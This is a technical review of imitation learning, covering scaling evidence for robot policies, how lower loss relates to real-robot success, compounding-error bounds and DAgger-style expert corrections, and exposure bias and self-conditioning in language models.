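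Xiaomi reports a similar trend for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The model's error in predicting held-out actions fell as Xiaomi enlarged the network and pretrained it on more of the company's 100,000 hours of gripper recordings. After further training on robot data, the model's success rate in unfamiliar homes with unfamiliar objects also rose with network size and the amount of pretraining data. Xiaomi saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

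The pretrained model also learned new tasks from few demonstrations. With an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task, its success rate averaged 75% across four tasks: packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing a box. The older robot model π0.5 averaged 40% with the same demonstrations. With under 40 hours per task, Xiaomi's model averaged 85% and π0.5 averaged 53%, though the Xiaomi model's success rate on the printer task fell from 70% to 60%. Every single-task result is a multiple of 10%, which suggests few trials. The two models differ in more than the size of their training data, so comparisons between versions of Xiaomi's model are better evidence about scale.

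Allshire and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps with four delicate tasks: taking a credit card out of a wallet, sorting Lego bricks, putting the cap on a pen and unscrewing a bottle. For each task, they compared a policy trained only on that task with policies first trained on 3,500 or 7,000 hours of varied robot data. The policies with more pretraining did better on all four. In other experiments, longer training and larger batches of examples also improved real-robot performance. They also compared four network sizes, from 153 million to 1.93 billion parameters, and the larger networks reached a lower training loss for the same amount of computation.

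The claims about scale in this research rest on different kinds of measurement.

| Source | What increased | Evidence from prediction | Evidence from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Computation | Loss on game recordings | None for this game |
| Huang and colleagues | Data and network size | Loss on driving recordings | Faults in planned paths |
| Lin and colleagues | Objects and environments | None | Scores in real-robot trials |
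| Generalist | Network size | Error in predicted actions | None |
| Generalist | Pretraining data | Loss and error in predicted actions | Real-robot success |
| Xiaomi | Data and network size | Error in predicted actions | Real-robot success |
| Allshire and colleagues | Pretraining data | None | Real-robot performance |
| Allshire and colleagues | Network size | Training loss | None |

The evidence that scaling helps robots complete tasks is stronger for data than for model size. Researchers who tested larger networks more often measured only how well the networks predicted. Those results matter in practice only if better prediction leads to better behaviour.

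### Does lower loss mean better behaviour?

Pearce and colleagues argue that clones with lower prediction loss also play better, provided the model never trains on the same example twice. They reanalysed an earlier study of clones that played NetHack and three Atari games. The demonstrators were skilled programs, and the simple games made it easy to test many clones. Across networks of different sizes, the correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.94 to −0.98, so clones that predicted better almost always played better. Pearce and colleagues suspect that other researchers have found weaker links because they trained repeatedly on small datasets, which can cause overfitting.

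Robot developers usually train on the same recordings many times. Allshire and colleagues therefore checked three measures against success on real robots, using many saved training checkpoints from policies with different designs and batch sizes. The robots threw bottles into a bin, loaded plates into a rack and turned mugs the right way up, with 50 trials per task.

The first two measures were the policy's losses on the training recordings and on held-out ones. These policies turn noise into actions step by step, so both losses measure how well the network predicts a single step. The third, action error, was the distance between the policy's finished actions and the operator's actions in held-out recordings.

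Policies with a lower training loss or action error did significantly better on the robots, and action error had the strongest link with success. Held-out loss had no significant link with success. In one run, held-out loss fell and then rose, while the robot kept getting better at its tasks. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss, as is common elsewhere in machine learning, would have produced a worse policy.

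Action error can mislead too. Developers can lower it by using fewer steps to turn noise into an action, without making the robot any better. Using fewer steps probably keeps the output closer to an average of the recorded actions, which lowers the error even when that average is a bad action. Lin and colleagues also found that action error on held-out data often did not match their robots' performance, so they relied on trials.

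Simulated trials were a better guide to performance on the real robot. Allshire and colleagues built simulated versions of their tasks and tested 12 saved policies both in simulation and on the robot. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.85 for completed tasks and 0.91 for partial progress.

### Overfitting and dataset size in OCBench

Park and Levine made a similar comparison on OCBench's simulated tasks. They trained flow policies on 30,000 demonstrations of a task with two blocks and 10,000 demonstrations of an easier task. On both, held-out loss reached its minimum early and then kept rising, but the success rate generally did not drop. By the end of training, the success rate was much higher than when held-out loss was lowest.

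A larger dataset could even make the policy slightly worse. Policies for moving a single block did better with 10,000 demonstrations than with 50,000, and on the easier task they also did better with 10,000 than with 30,000. The differences were statistically significant and held on average across four separately generated datasets of each size. Researchers in driving and robotics had seen such reversals before and suspected that their larger datasets contained different or more biased behaviour. That cannot be the cause here, because the same program generated all the demonstrations.

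One of three explanations Park and Levine considered is that flow loss is the wrong measure. Action error tracked the success rate more closely than flow loss did, but it stopped improving after about 200,000 training steps while the success rate kept rising. It also did not fully explain why a larger dataset could give worse results.

A lack of network capacity for the larger dataset does not fully explain the result. When the researchers trained networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, those trained on the smaller dataset still performed better.

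The remaining explanation is that overfitting keeps the robot close to the demonstrations. An overfitted policy may work like a lookup table, as He and colleagues proposed for diffusion policies, and copy a movement from the most similar recording. In a new arrangement of blocks, a copied movement is often good enough, and it keeps the robot in situations that resemble the recordings. Park and Levine have only indirect evidence for this so far. If they are right, this explanation could also account for the real-robot results, in which success correlated with training loss but not with held-out loss.

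### Why simple tasks need large networks

Older simulated benchmarks typically use networks with about half a million parameters, and larger networks bring little benefit. On two OCBench tasks, success kept improving as networks grew to about 500 million parameters, even though they received exact positions rather than images. The difference seems to come from OCBench's more human-like demonstrations.

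Park and Levine also checked whether flow matching was responsible for the need for large networks, since it may need more capacity than other methods. Small networks that represented actions as tokens did better than small flow networks, but the token policies also improved as they grew, so flow matching can explain only part of the need. The remaining explanation is that human-like behaviour is hard to fit, even in a single task with perfect perception. This gives some support to Generalist's finding that a billion parameters can be too few for a large collection of real recordings.

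### The same information on different scales

In another experiment, Park and Levine trained policies on a constant supply of new demonstrations, so the policies could not overfit. They gave every policy the same information about the scene and changed only the scale of the numbers, for example by multiplying all the position coordinates by 10 or 0.1. The losses and action errors were almost identical, but the success rates differed substantially.

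This limits what we can conclude from the strong correlations in Atari and NetHack. Those clones shared a design and differed in size, and loss may reliably predict performance in such cases. The OCBench policies also never trained on the same demonstration twice, but their losses did not predict the differences in success.

Park and Levine think the scale of the inputs affects how a policy behaves in situations that were not in its training data. For example, a policy whose inputs emphasise the position of a block may cope better with a new arrangement than one whose inputs emphasise the angles of the robot's joints. To check this, they let the policies for the single-disk Tower of Hanoi act on their own. The demonstration program made a fresh plan in each situation a policy reached, and they compared the policy's action with the program's. The difference between the two actions tracked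 success better than error on held-out recordings did, though this measure still penalised a policy for choosing a different but equally good action. The program can supply a correct action for any situation the robot gets into with almost no effort, but on a real robot a person would have to do it.

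## Why small errors grow, and how expert corrections limit them

An error during a rollout can lead a clone into unfamiliar situations, where it is more likely to err again. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps in the rollout.

### The quadratic bound

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. For a car, a step might cost 1 if the car is off the road and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the T situations in an expert's run. The argument has four steps:

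1. Start the clone and the expert in the same place, with the same traffic and weather. Until the clone first picks a different action, both go through the same situations.
2. The clone can therefore make its first error at step t only if it errs in the situation that the expert reaches at step t. Call the probability of this εₜ.
3. After its first error, the clone may be somewhere the recordings never covered. At worst it loses every remaining step, and there are at most T of them.
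4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T T. The error probabilities add up to Tε, so the total is at most εT².

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step and a task of T = 100 steps, the clone makes an average of 0.1 errors per run if errors are independent and don't affect later steps. If it never recovers from its first error, that step and every later one are lost, so step t is lost with probability 1 − 0.999ᵗ. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of about 4.9 lost steps, 49 times the 0.1 in the first case. The table gives the average number of lost steps for longer tasks with the same ε.

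| T | Errors do no later harm | No recovery from the first error | Bound, εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 368 | 1,000 |

If the clone cannot recover, doubling the horizon T from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows at longer horizons because a clone cannot lose more than T steps. At T = 1,000, the bound allows the clone to lose the whole run, so it is no longer informative.

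The bound for T = 100 is about twice 4.9 because it also covers clones whose errors come early. A clone that errs with probability 0.1 on the first step and never afterwards has the same average error per step, 0.001. If it cannot recover, it loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps on average, which equals the bound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give another example of quadratic growth, from work by Matti Kääriäinen in 2006. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It errs with probability ε when it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own output. The expected number of mistakes can be

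T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

which is 4.7 for the values above. The formula fits a sequence of two symbols in which one error reverses every later answer until another error reverses them back. Even this chance of recovery barely reduces the total when errors are rare.

### Recoverability

Many mistakes do less damage than this. A driver who drifts half a metre off course on an empty road can correct it in a second or two. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Missing the last exit before a long bridge could ruin the whole journey, and in that case μ is close to T.

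An ordinary clone's errors can still grow when μ is small, because recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. To limit that growth, the clone needs to choose the expert's action in the situations it reaches itself.

Ross and colleagues proved a better bound for a clone that can do this. Imagine that the clone controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Letting the clone control one more step adds to the cost only if the clone errs on that step, and then by at most μ. Extending the clone's control from no steps to all T steps therefore adds at most

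μTε,

where ε is now the clone's average error in its own situations. If ε is 0.001, T is 100 and one error costs at most five steps, the clone loses at most 0.5 steps on average. The earlier bound was 10.

### DAgger

The remaining problem is to train a clone that makes few errors in the situations its own actions lead to, which nobody can list in advance. In a 2010 paper, Ross and Bagnell proposed gradually replacing the expert with learned policies over several rounds of training. One of their methods trained a separate policy for each time step, which is impractical for long tasks. Another produced a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others.

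Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to train a single policy instead:

1. Record the expert and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

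If the policy drives onto the verge, for example, the expert says to steer back, and the next policy trains on that correction. Pomerleau calculated such corrections from the geometry of the road, while DAgger gets them from the expert, so it also works where no formula exists. The expert can share control in early rounds so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations that later policies will never reach. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, however, giving the policy full control after the first round often worked best.

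After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μT, at least one of the policies does worse than the expert by at most μTε plus a constant, where ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. The proof treats each round as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and then finds out how well it did in the situations it reached. Each round, DAgger chooses the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. Under suitable conditions, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy, so at least one policy in the series must have a loss nearly that low in the situations it reaches itself.

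One condition is that the loss has a simple bowl shape, which is not true of a deep network's loss as a function of its weights. Gao and colleagues also point out that the bound depends on how well a policy can match the expert in the situations visited, and does not guarantee good results from limited data. In practice, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, with a person as the expert, and at *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert.

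The main drawback of expert corrections is the time they take. Every hour of driving by the clone produces tens of thousands of situations to label, and every new round adds more. The expert also has to choose steering angles for a car that the clone is steering. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, expect labelling a clone's entire run to take more effort than recording a new demonstration of the same length.

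### Human takeovers

Developers now often save time by having a person watch the policy and take over only when it gets into trouble. Yue and colleagues did this with their game-playing model. When the model got stuck or behaved strangely, the person guided it back to a normal situation and then returned control. The researchers trained only on the person's actions, masking out the loss on the model's own. The corrections made up less than 1% of the labelled data, or at most about 83 hours.

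Allshire and colleagues used operator takeovers to teach a robot to fold a cardboard box. Their pretrained policy never succeeded at this. They trained it further on ten hours of demonstrations, recorded under a stricter procedure so that operators would work more alike, but its performance was only 24%. The policy had learned the general sequence but could not make the small adjustments the task required. The researchers therefore ran the policy until it struggled, and then an operator took over and finished the box.

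Each round produced 1 to 1.5 hours of data. The operator was in control for about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second, so the two rounds together included only 27 to 41 minutes of corrections. The drop suggests that the policy needed less correction, although it also depends on how soon the operator chose to step in. Allshire and colleagues describe the corrections as crucial for good performance on this task.

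In each round, 80% of the training examples came from earlier data, 10% from the new corrections and 10% from the parts of the new runs where the policy was in control. In the first round, this gave each moment of correction about 2.3 times the weight of a moment under the policy's control. Training only on corrections made the policy worse, partly because the researchers had recorded the original demonstrations inside enclosures and the corrections outside them. The policy could learn to associate certain movements with the surroundings instead of with the state of the box.

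Unlike in the original DAgger, the expert's actions control the robot during a takeover, and there are no expert labels for the moments before it, when the policy was getting into difficulty. A policy can therefore learn to escape from trouble without learning to avoid it. But operators can correct the robot by doing the task, which is easier than judging thousands of still images.

Someone still has to watch the robot unless it can ask for help. Gao and colleagues describe a method called ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or its estimated chance of completing the task is low. The method trains several policies and treats a situation as unfamiliar when their actions disagree. This saves the operator's time, but the robot may not ask for help if the policies agree on a wrong action and the estimated chance of success is high. HG-DAgger lets the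 person decide when to intervene and uses the interventions to learn how much uncertainty is safe.

### Noise injection

A simpler way to record recoveries is to disturb the expert's actions. While a person drives, a computer adds small random movements to the steering, and the driver corrects the car as it wanders. The recording keeps the driver's commands without the added movements, so a clone trains on the right response to many small deviations. The method needs no trained clone and only one round of recording.

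Random disturbances are less precise than DAgger because they do not show where a particular clone will go wrong. From a small steering error, the clone may learn how to return to its lane, but not what to do after taking the wrong exit. Larger disturbances would cover more serious mistakes, but they would be dangerous on a real road.

### The horizon result for log loss

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how small the total loss can be after training with the log loss on n complete demonstrations. They found that a longer task is not necessarily harder to clone.

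Since minimising the log loss maximises the probability of the recorded runs, standard statistical results limit how much the distribution of the clone's runs can differ from that of the expert's. Foster and colleagues measure the difference by the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the probabilities that the expert and the clone give to a run, and the sum covers all possible runs. D² is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 2 if they have no runs in common. If the clone is one of |Π| candidate policies and the expert is another, or the same one, then with probability at least 1 − δ

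D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the probability that the clone ever departs from the expert's choices is at most 4D². It does not matter whether one measures this probability on the expert's runs or on the clone's, because the two are identical up to the first departure. If the total score for a run lies between 0 and R, a departure can cost at most R. The expected loss is therefore at most about

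8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

This formula does not include the horizon, so with a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.4% of R whether the task takes a hundred steps or a thousand. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, but Foster and colleagues extend the result to infinite families of policies, using a suitable measure of their complexity.

The quadratic bound is still correct, but ε can fall as the task gets longer, because every step of a longer demonstration gives the network more information about the same policy. If the clone's errors are spread evenly over a run and the chance of at least one error in a run stays fixed, ε falls in proportion to 1/T, so εT² grows only in proportion to T.

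If each step can earn up to 1 point, the maximum total score R equals the number of steps T, and the loss grows in proportion to T. DAgger's guarantee gives the same growth when mistakes are easy to correct. The number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed level depends on the score, the expert and whether one network handles every step.

| Policy | Expert's choices | Score | Demonstrations needed |
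|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | Always the same | Fixed range for the run | No growth with T |
| One shared network | Always the same | Up to 1 per step | In proportion to T |
| One network per step | Always the same | Fixed range for the run | In proportion to T |
| One network per step | Always the same | Up to 1 per step | In proportion to T² |
| One shared network | Vary at random | Fixed range for the run | No growth with T |
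| One shared network | Vary at random | Up to 1 per step | In proportion to T² in the worst case |

Current systems almost always share one network across all steps. Sharing matters because a separate network for step 50 would get only one example from each demonstration.

When the expert's choices vary, as people's usually do, the clone has to estimate proportions, such as the 70% of drivers who turn left. Small errors in these estimates take many examples to remove, so halving the loss can require four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Growth with T is again proportional if no single action can raise or lower the remaining score by much.

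To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained clones of a simulated walking figure and of a program that plays the Atari game *Beamrider*. They varied the length of the runs and scaled the scores so that the expert's total stayed the same. The walking clone's shortfall against its expert did not grow with longer runs, and the *Beamrider* clone did slightly better on them. Each clone had the same network design as its expert, so it could represent the expert exactly. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences increased the shortfall, but they also required a more complex expert network.

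### Whether an interactive expert helps

Foster and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, an expert who answers questions during training cannot improve on this result, even when μ is 1 and every mistake is therefore easy to correct.

Suppose, for example, that one car journey in n takes place entirely in fog, and that two possible experts drive the same way in clear weather but differently in fog. Every wrong action adds one to the loss and has no later effect. After n journeys, the learner has about a 37% chance of never having met fog. It then has to guess which expert to copy, and a wrong guess makes every one of the T steps in a foggy journey wrong. Since only one journey in n is foggy, the average loss is of order T/n. Letting the learner ask the expert about the situations it reaches doesn't help, because it hasn't reached fog.

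This result does not apply to every task. Foster and colleagues constructed a task in which the expert's first action is random and hard to imitate, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. DAgger needs only a few runs to learn the correction, while ordinary cloning has to learn the complicated first action and may need very many demonstrations. In another example, a learner could identify the expert's policy by going to a situation the expert never visits and asking what the expert would do there, but DAgger does not seek out such situations. The researchers call these examples somewhat contrived, but still expect interaction to help with some practical problems.

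The comparison also depends on how one counts the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count complete runs, so a DAgger expert has to label all T situations in each one. Li and Zhang count individual labels instead. Their version of DAgger, STAGGER, lets the current policy act, asks the expert about one randomly chosen situation from the run, and updates the policy before the next run. For an expert whose choices never vary and whom the policy can represent, its loss after N labels is at most of order

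μT log|Π|/N.

Suppose a label on request costs C times as much as one action in an ordinary demonstration. For the price of N labels, a developer could instead record CN/T demonstrations, for which the cloning bound is of order RT log|Π|/(CN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. If a task has 1,000 steps worth one point each and a mistake loses at most ten points, STAGGER keeps this advantage until a label costs nearly 100 times as much as a recorded action.

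Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps, with trained networks as the experts. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones. They also proposed starting from ordinary demonstrations and then asking for labels, so that the expert doesn't spend time correcting an untrained policy's blunders. The guarantee for this approach is not much worse than that of the better method. The experiments support DAgger's original purpose, but their experts were programs that supply labels instantly, without the difficulties a person would have.

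### When the network cannot represent the expert

The horizon result assumes that some setting of the network's weights would reproduce the expert exactly. This assumption fails if the driver acts on a sign seen a minute ago but the policy receives only the current image, or if a small network has to copy a much larger one. Rohatgi and colleagues studied imitation in cases where the assumption fails.

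Even the best policy a network can represent may differ from the expert. If its squared Hellinger distance from the expert is ε², where ε now measures the mismatch over a whole run, training with log loss can produce a clone whose squared distance is of order ε²T, up to a constant limit. More demonstrations do not solve the problem, because the log loss itself can be lower for the wrong policy.

A hypothetical network can represent only two policies, A and B. Policy A matches the driver except on snow, which occurs on one journey in 1,000, and there it gives each of the driver's actions a probability of 0.01. Policy B matches the driver except at one junction on every journey, where it gives the correct turn a probability of 0.5. Policy A is better because it drives 999 of every 1,000 journeys correctly, while B takes the wrong turn on half of them.

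Policy B's average log loss is 0.69 nats per journey, regardless of the journey's length. Policy A loses 4.6 nats on every step in snow, an average of 0.0046T nats per journey. Training therefore selects A when T = 100, where A's average loss is 0.46, but switches to B when T = 200, where A's loss rises to 0.92. The longer journey makes the clone much worse, even though A, the better policy, is still available.

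Rohatgi and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how much changing the loss can help. Any method that trains on a sum of separate losses for each step can have a distance of order T times the smallest possible one, even with unlimited data. The result also covers some methods that query the expert during training. However, the proof does not show that every practical mismatch between the expert and the best policy leads to a large error, because the mismatch in its example is extremely small.

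With another method, the ρ-estimator, errors do not grow with the horizon at all. It compares pairs of candidate policies by the probabilities they give to whole runs, and limits how much any single run can count. In the example above, a snowy journey could count against policy A only up to a fixed amount. Searching over all pairs of policies is impractical for a large network. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that, for one simple family of models, no efficient algorithm can come close to the same guarantee, assuming a standard cryptographic problem is hard.

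### Continuous actions

A clone can match a driver's choice between left and right, but it will almost never match the steering angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difference undermines both the 2010 and the 2024 analyses. A clone that learns a smooth curve from n exact points on it can bring its average error down to about 1/n and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere, so its error rate is 100% if any difference from the expert counts as an error.

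Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the horizon even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance shrinks exponentially over time. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and completely predictable.

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that produce identical demonstrations. In a simplified version with one particular choice of numbers, an object has a sideways displacement s and a forward displacement f, and the policy can push it sideways by u. At the next step, the sideways displacement is

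1.2s + 0.3f + u in system 1, and −0.95s + 0.3f + u in system 2.

All the demonstrations start with s = 0. In both systems, the expert pushes by −0.3f, which keeps s at zero, while f shrinks by the same amount at each step. The recordings therefore don't show which system produced them. But if there were a sideways displacement, the expert for system 1 would add −1.2s to the push, and the expert for system 2 would add 0.95s.

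A clone that has learned the demonstrated push must also have some response, ks, to a sideways displacement s. At each step, the displacement is multiplied by 1.2 + k in system 1 and by −0.95 + k in system 2. It shrinks only if k is between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1, and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2, so no value of k works for both. The best compromise is k = −0.125, with which the displacement grows by 7.5% per step in either system. After 100 steps, a small initial error is nearly 1,400 times as large.

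Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, because the link between s and f keeps system 1 stable when nobody pushes. The clone loses this stability by copying the expert's push of −0.3f. In the researchers' simulations of a hard case of this kind, staying still or moving at random led to larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every learned policy.

The full theorem covers smooth policies that choose actions from the current situation, with either no randomness or the same amount in every situation. For some tasks, their error when acting is at least of order 1.05ᵀ times the smallest achievable error on the demonstrations, until it reaches a limit. At T = 100, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary robots' errors need not grow this fast. Policies outside these restrictions can avoid the bound, and in the simulations diffusion policies did better than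 policies trained with squared error, particularly with action chunks. But if the system is unstable without the expert's control, exponential growth can be unavoidable for any method that learns only from recordings.

The two-system example also shows why noise injection can help. If a disturbance had moved the object slightly sideways during recording, the experts' different responses would have shown which system was being recorded. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the error in ordinary cloning grows by a factor proportional to T, rather than exponentially, when the expert's situations are spread widely enough in every direction, the policies are smooth, the expert steadily corrects disturbances and the training error is small. Random noise can provide enough spread if the controls can move the system in every direction.

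Sorting the actions into bins makes exact matches possible again, but introduces a rounding error that more demonstrations cannot remove. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the loss in performance from this error grows no faster than a power of T if two conditions hold. The system must be stable around the expert's runs, and small changes in the situation must cause only small changes in the probabilities of the binned actions. A completely predictable expert can fail the second condition, because a tiny change in its steering angle may move the action into the next bin. Learned methods of compressing actions can also fail it, even when their average rounding error is small, and Cao and Xie found simple bins less prone to this problem.

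## Error growth in language models

Errors can compound in text generation, as they can in driving. A few badly chosen tokens can lead a language model into a passage unlike anything in its training data.

### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem, called exposure bias, in networks that wrote captions for images. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, they mixed some of the network's own words into its training.

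Before each prediction, a program randomly gave the network either the correct previous word or the network's own guess at it. At first the program nearly always supplied the correct word, because an untrained network guesses almost at random. The share of guesses rose as training went on.

The captions' score on BLEU-4, which measures how many short runs of words a caption shares with human-written captions, rose from 28.8 to 30.6. The team won a captioning contest in 2015 with the method. Some of the gain came from exposure to noise, since using random words instead of the network's guesses also raised the score, to 29.2. A network that always received its own guesses scored 11.2.

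Scheduled sampling changes the input but keeps the recorded target. If the recorded caption is "a dog runs on a beach" and the network guesses "large" in place of "dog", the next target is still "runs", so the network is trained to follow "a large" with "runs". DAgger would instead ask an expert what should come after "a large".

### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the worry a starker form on a slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.) Suppose each token has the same probability e of ruining the answer. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

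(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same formula for length. With accuracy p per step, a model completes a task with probability s if the task has about

H = ln s / ln p

steps. For even odds, s is 0.5. The table applies the formula to three levels of accuracy.

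| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha and colleagues use the same algebra that LeCun used to predict failure, but they draw the hopeful conclusion that slow progress on single steps can go together with fast progress on long tasks. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

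The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never recovers from an error. Both assumptions are false for real models, but correcting them does not always give a more optimistic prediction.

### Errors are not spread evenly

Most tokens in an answer are hard to get wrong. If someone asks which bridge is shut, the answer depends on the name of the bridge and hardly at all on the words around it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore split the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, with error rate e₁, and the rest, with a much lower error rate e₂. The probability of a correct answer becomes

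(1 − e₁)ᵏ(1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In one cited measurement, about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer has about 90 of these key tokens. If the error rate is 1% on key tokens and zero on the others, the whole answer is correct about 40% of the time, compared with about 0.004% if the error rate is 1% on all 1,000 tokens.

If the share of key tokens stays at 9%, accuracy still falls exponentially with length, though more slowly. An answer of 10,000 tokens has 900 key tokens and a 0.01% chance of being correct. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decline only by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. That assumption is plausible for an essay that develops one idea, but less so for a computer program in which every function has to work. They acknowledge that nobody has measured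 k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Errors also cluster, because one mistake can produce many wrong tokens. A model that names the wrong bridge, for example, will probably go on to describe the wrong bridge. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten wrong tokens on average. Almost every answer will contain an error if the wrong tokens occur independently, but if they always come in runs of ten, and the runs occur independently, about 37% of answers will have none.

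LeCun's e is also hard to define. Log loss penalises a model for giving "road" a higher probability than "bridge" when the author wrote "bridge", even though a report about a road can be just as sensible. Two competent writers with slightly different habits diverge in the same way, because the probability that one would have written the other's exact text shrinks exponentially with length. LeCun's e has to be the probability of a mistake that spoils the answer, which a model's loss on human text does not measure.

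### Excess accumulated error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, found a way to measure how much worse a model does on its own text. They compare its probabilities for the next token with those of an oracle, which stands in for the human author. At each position, the gap is the average of

log(oracle's probability / model's probability)

over the tokens the oracle might choose. Let ε be the average gap per token when the model continues human text. If a model's own writing caused no extra trouble, the total gap over l tokens would be lε. Let R be the total gap when the model actually continues its own text. The excess accumulated error, as a percentage, is

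100 × (R − lε)/(lε).

If ε is 0.1 nats and the text has 100 tokens, the total without accumulation is 10 nats. A measured total of 14 nats would mean an excess of 40%.

The team gave a small version of GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens. Their oracle was another copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia. When the model always took its most probable token, the excess was 61%, and it grew almost in proportion to the length of the text. The model tended to fall into loops, and in one example it repeated a sentence about a naval blockade until it reached the length limit.

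When the model sampled from its probabilities instead, the excess fell to 39%. Flattening the probabilities slightly, so that unlikely tokens came up more often, reduced it to 25%. The network was the same each time, so its error on human text did not change. Arora and colleagues suggest that a little randomness keeps the model from getting stuck in a loop that no author would write.

Perplexity cannot measure this error growth, because researchers calculate it on human text. In these experiments, its correlation with ε was 0.9997, but its correlation with the average gap on the model's own text was only 0.40.

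Errors did accumulate, but far more slowly than the quadratic bound allows. For a text of 500 tokens, that bound is an excess of 49,900%. The oracle may judge strange text badly, since it is a language model of the same family. Text with a low excess can also be false. At the setting with the smallest excess, GPT-2 wrote about an invented Civil War battle at "Camp Amish".

Earlier studies disagreed about the importance of exposure bias. In 2019 Tianxing He and others found that language models could recover from flawed text, which suggested that exposure bias was less important. Arora and colleagues reply that earlier studies on both sides did not define the problem precisely.

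In *DistillLens*, Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) build on Arora and colleagues' account of exposure bias to compare ways of training a small model to imitate a larger one. They plot the bias against the length of the generated text and report a lower bias for their method than for the standard one.

### The running-sum experiment

GPT-2 is old and small, and its continuations had no right answer. Sinha and colleagues tested much stronger models on a task where each step can be checked. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

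The researchers chose this task because it needs no planning or outside knowledge. The dictionary supplies the facts and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so a model can fail only in carrying out the steps.

The experiments used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer, although greater knowledge could not explain this, because all the models already had the knowledge they needed.

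The researchers also measured accuracy on each turn separately, by checking whether the model had correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the total should be 47 but the model has written 46, and the next word is worth 10, then 56 counts as correct. This accuracy would have stayed flat if the error rate were constant, but it fell as the task went on, so the overall decline was not only due to more steps giving more chances to fail.

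There were two possible causes. Models often do worse when their input gets long, whatever it contains, but these models might also have been reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To tell these causes apart, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than on the first turn even when the history contained no errors, so length caused some of the decline. But accuracy fell further with every increase in the proportion of planted errors. The histories were all the same length, so the errors themselves caused this further drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

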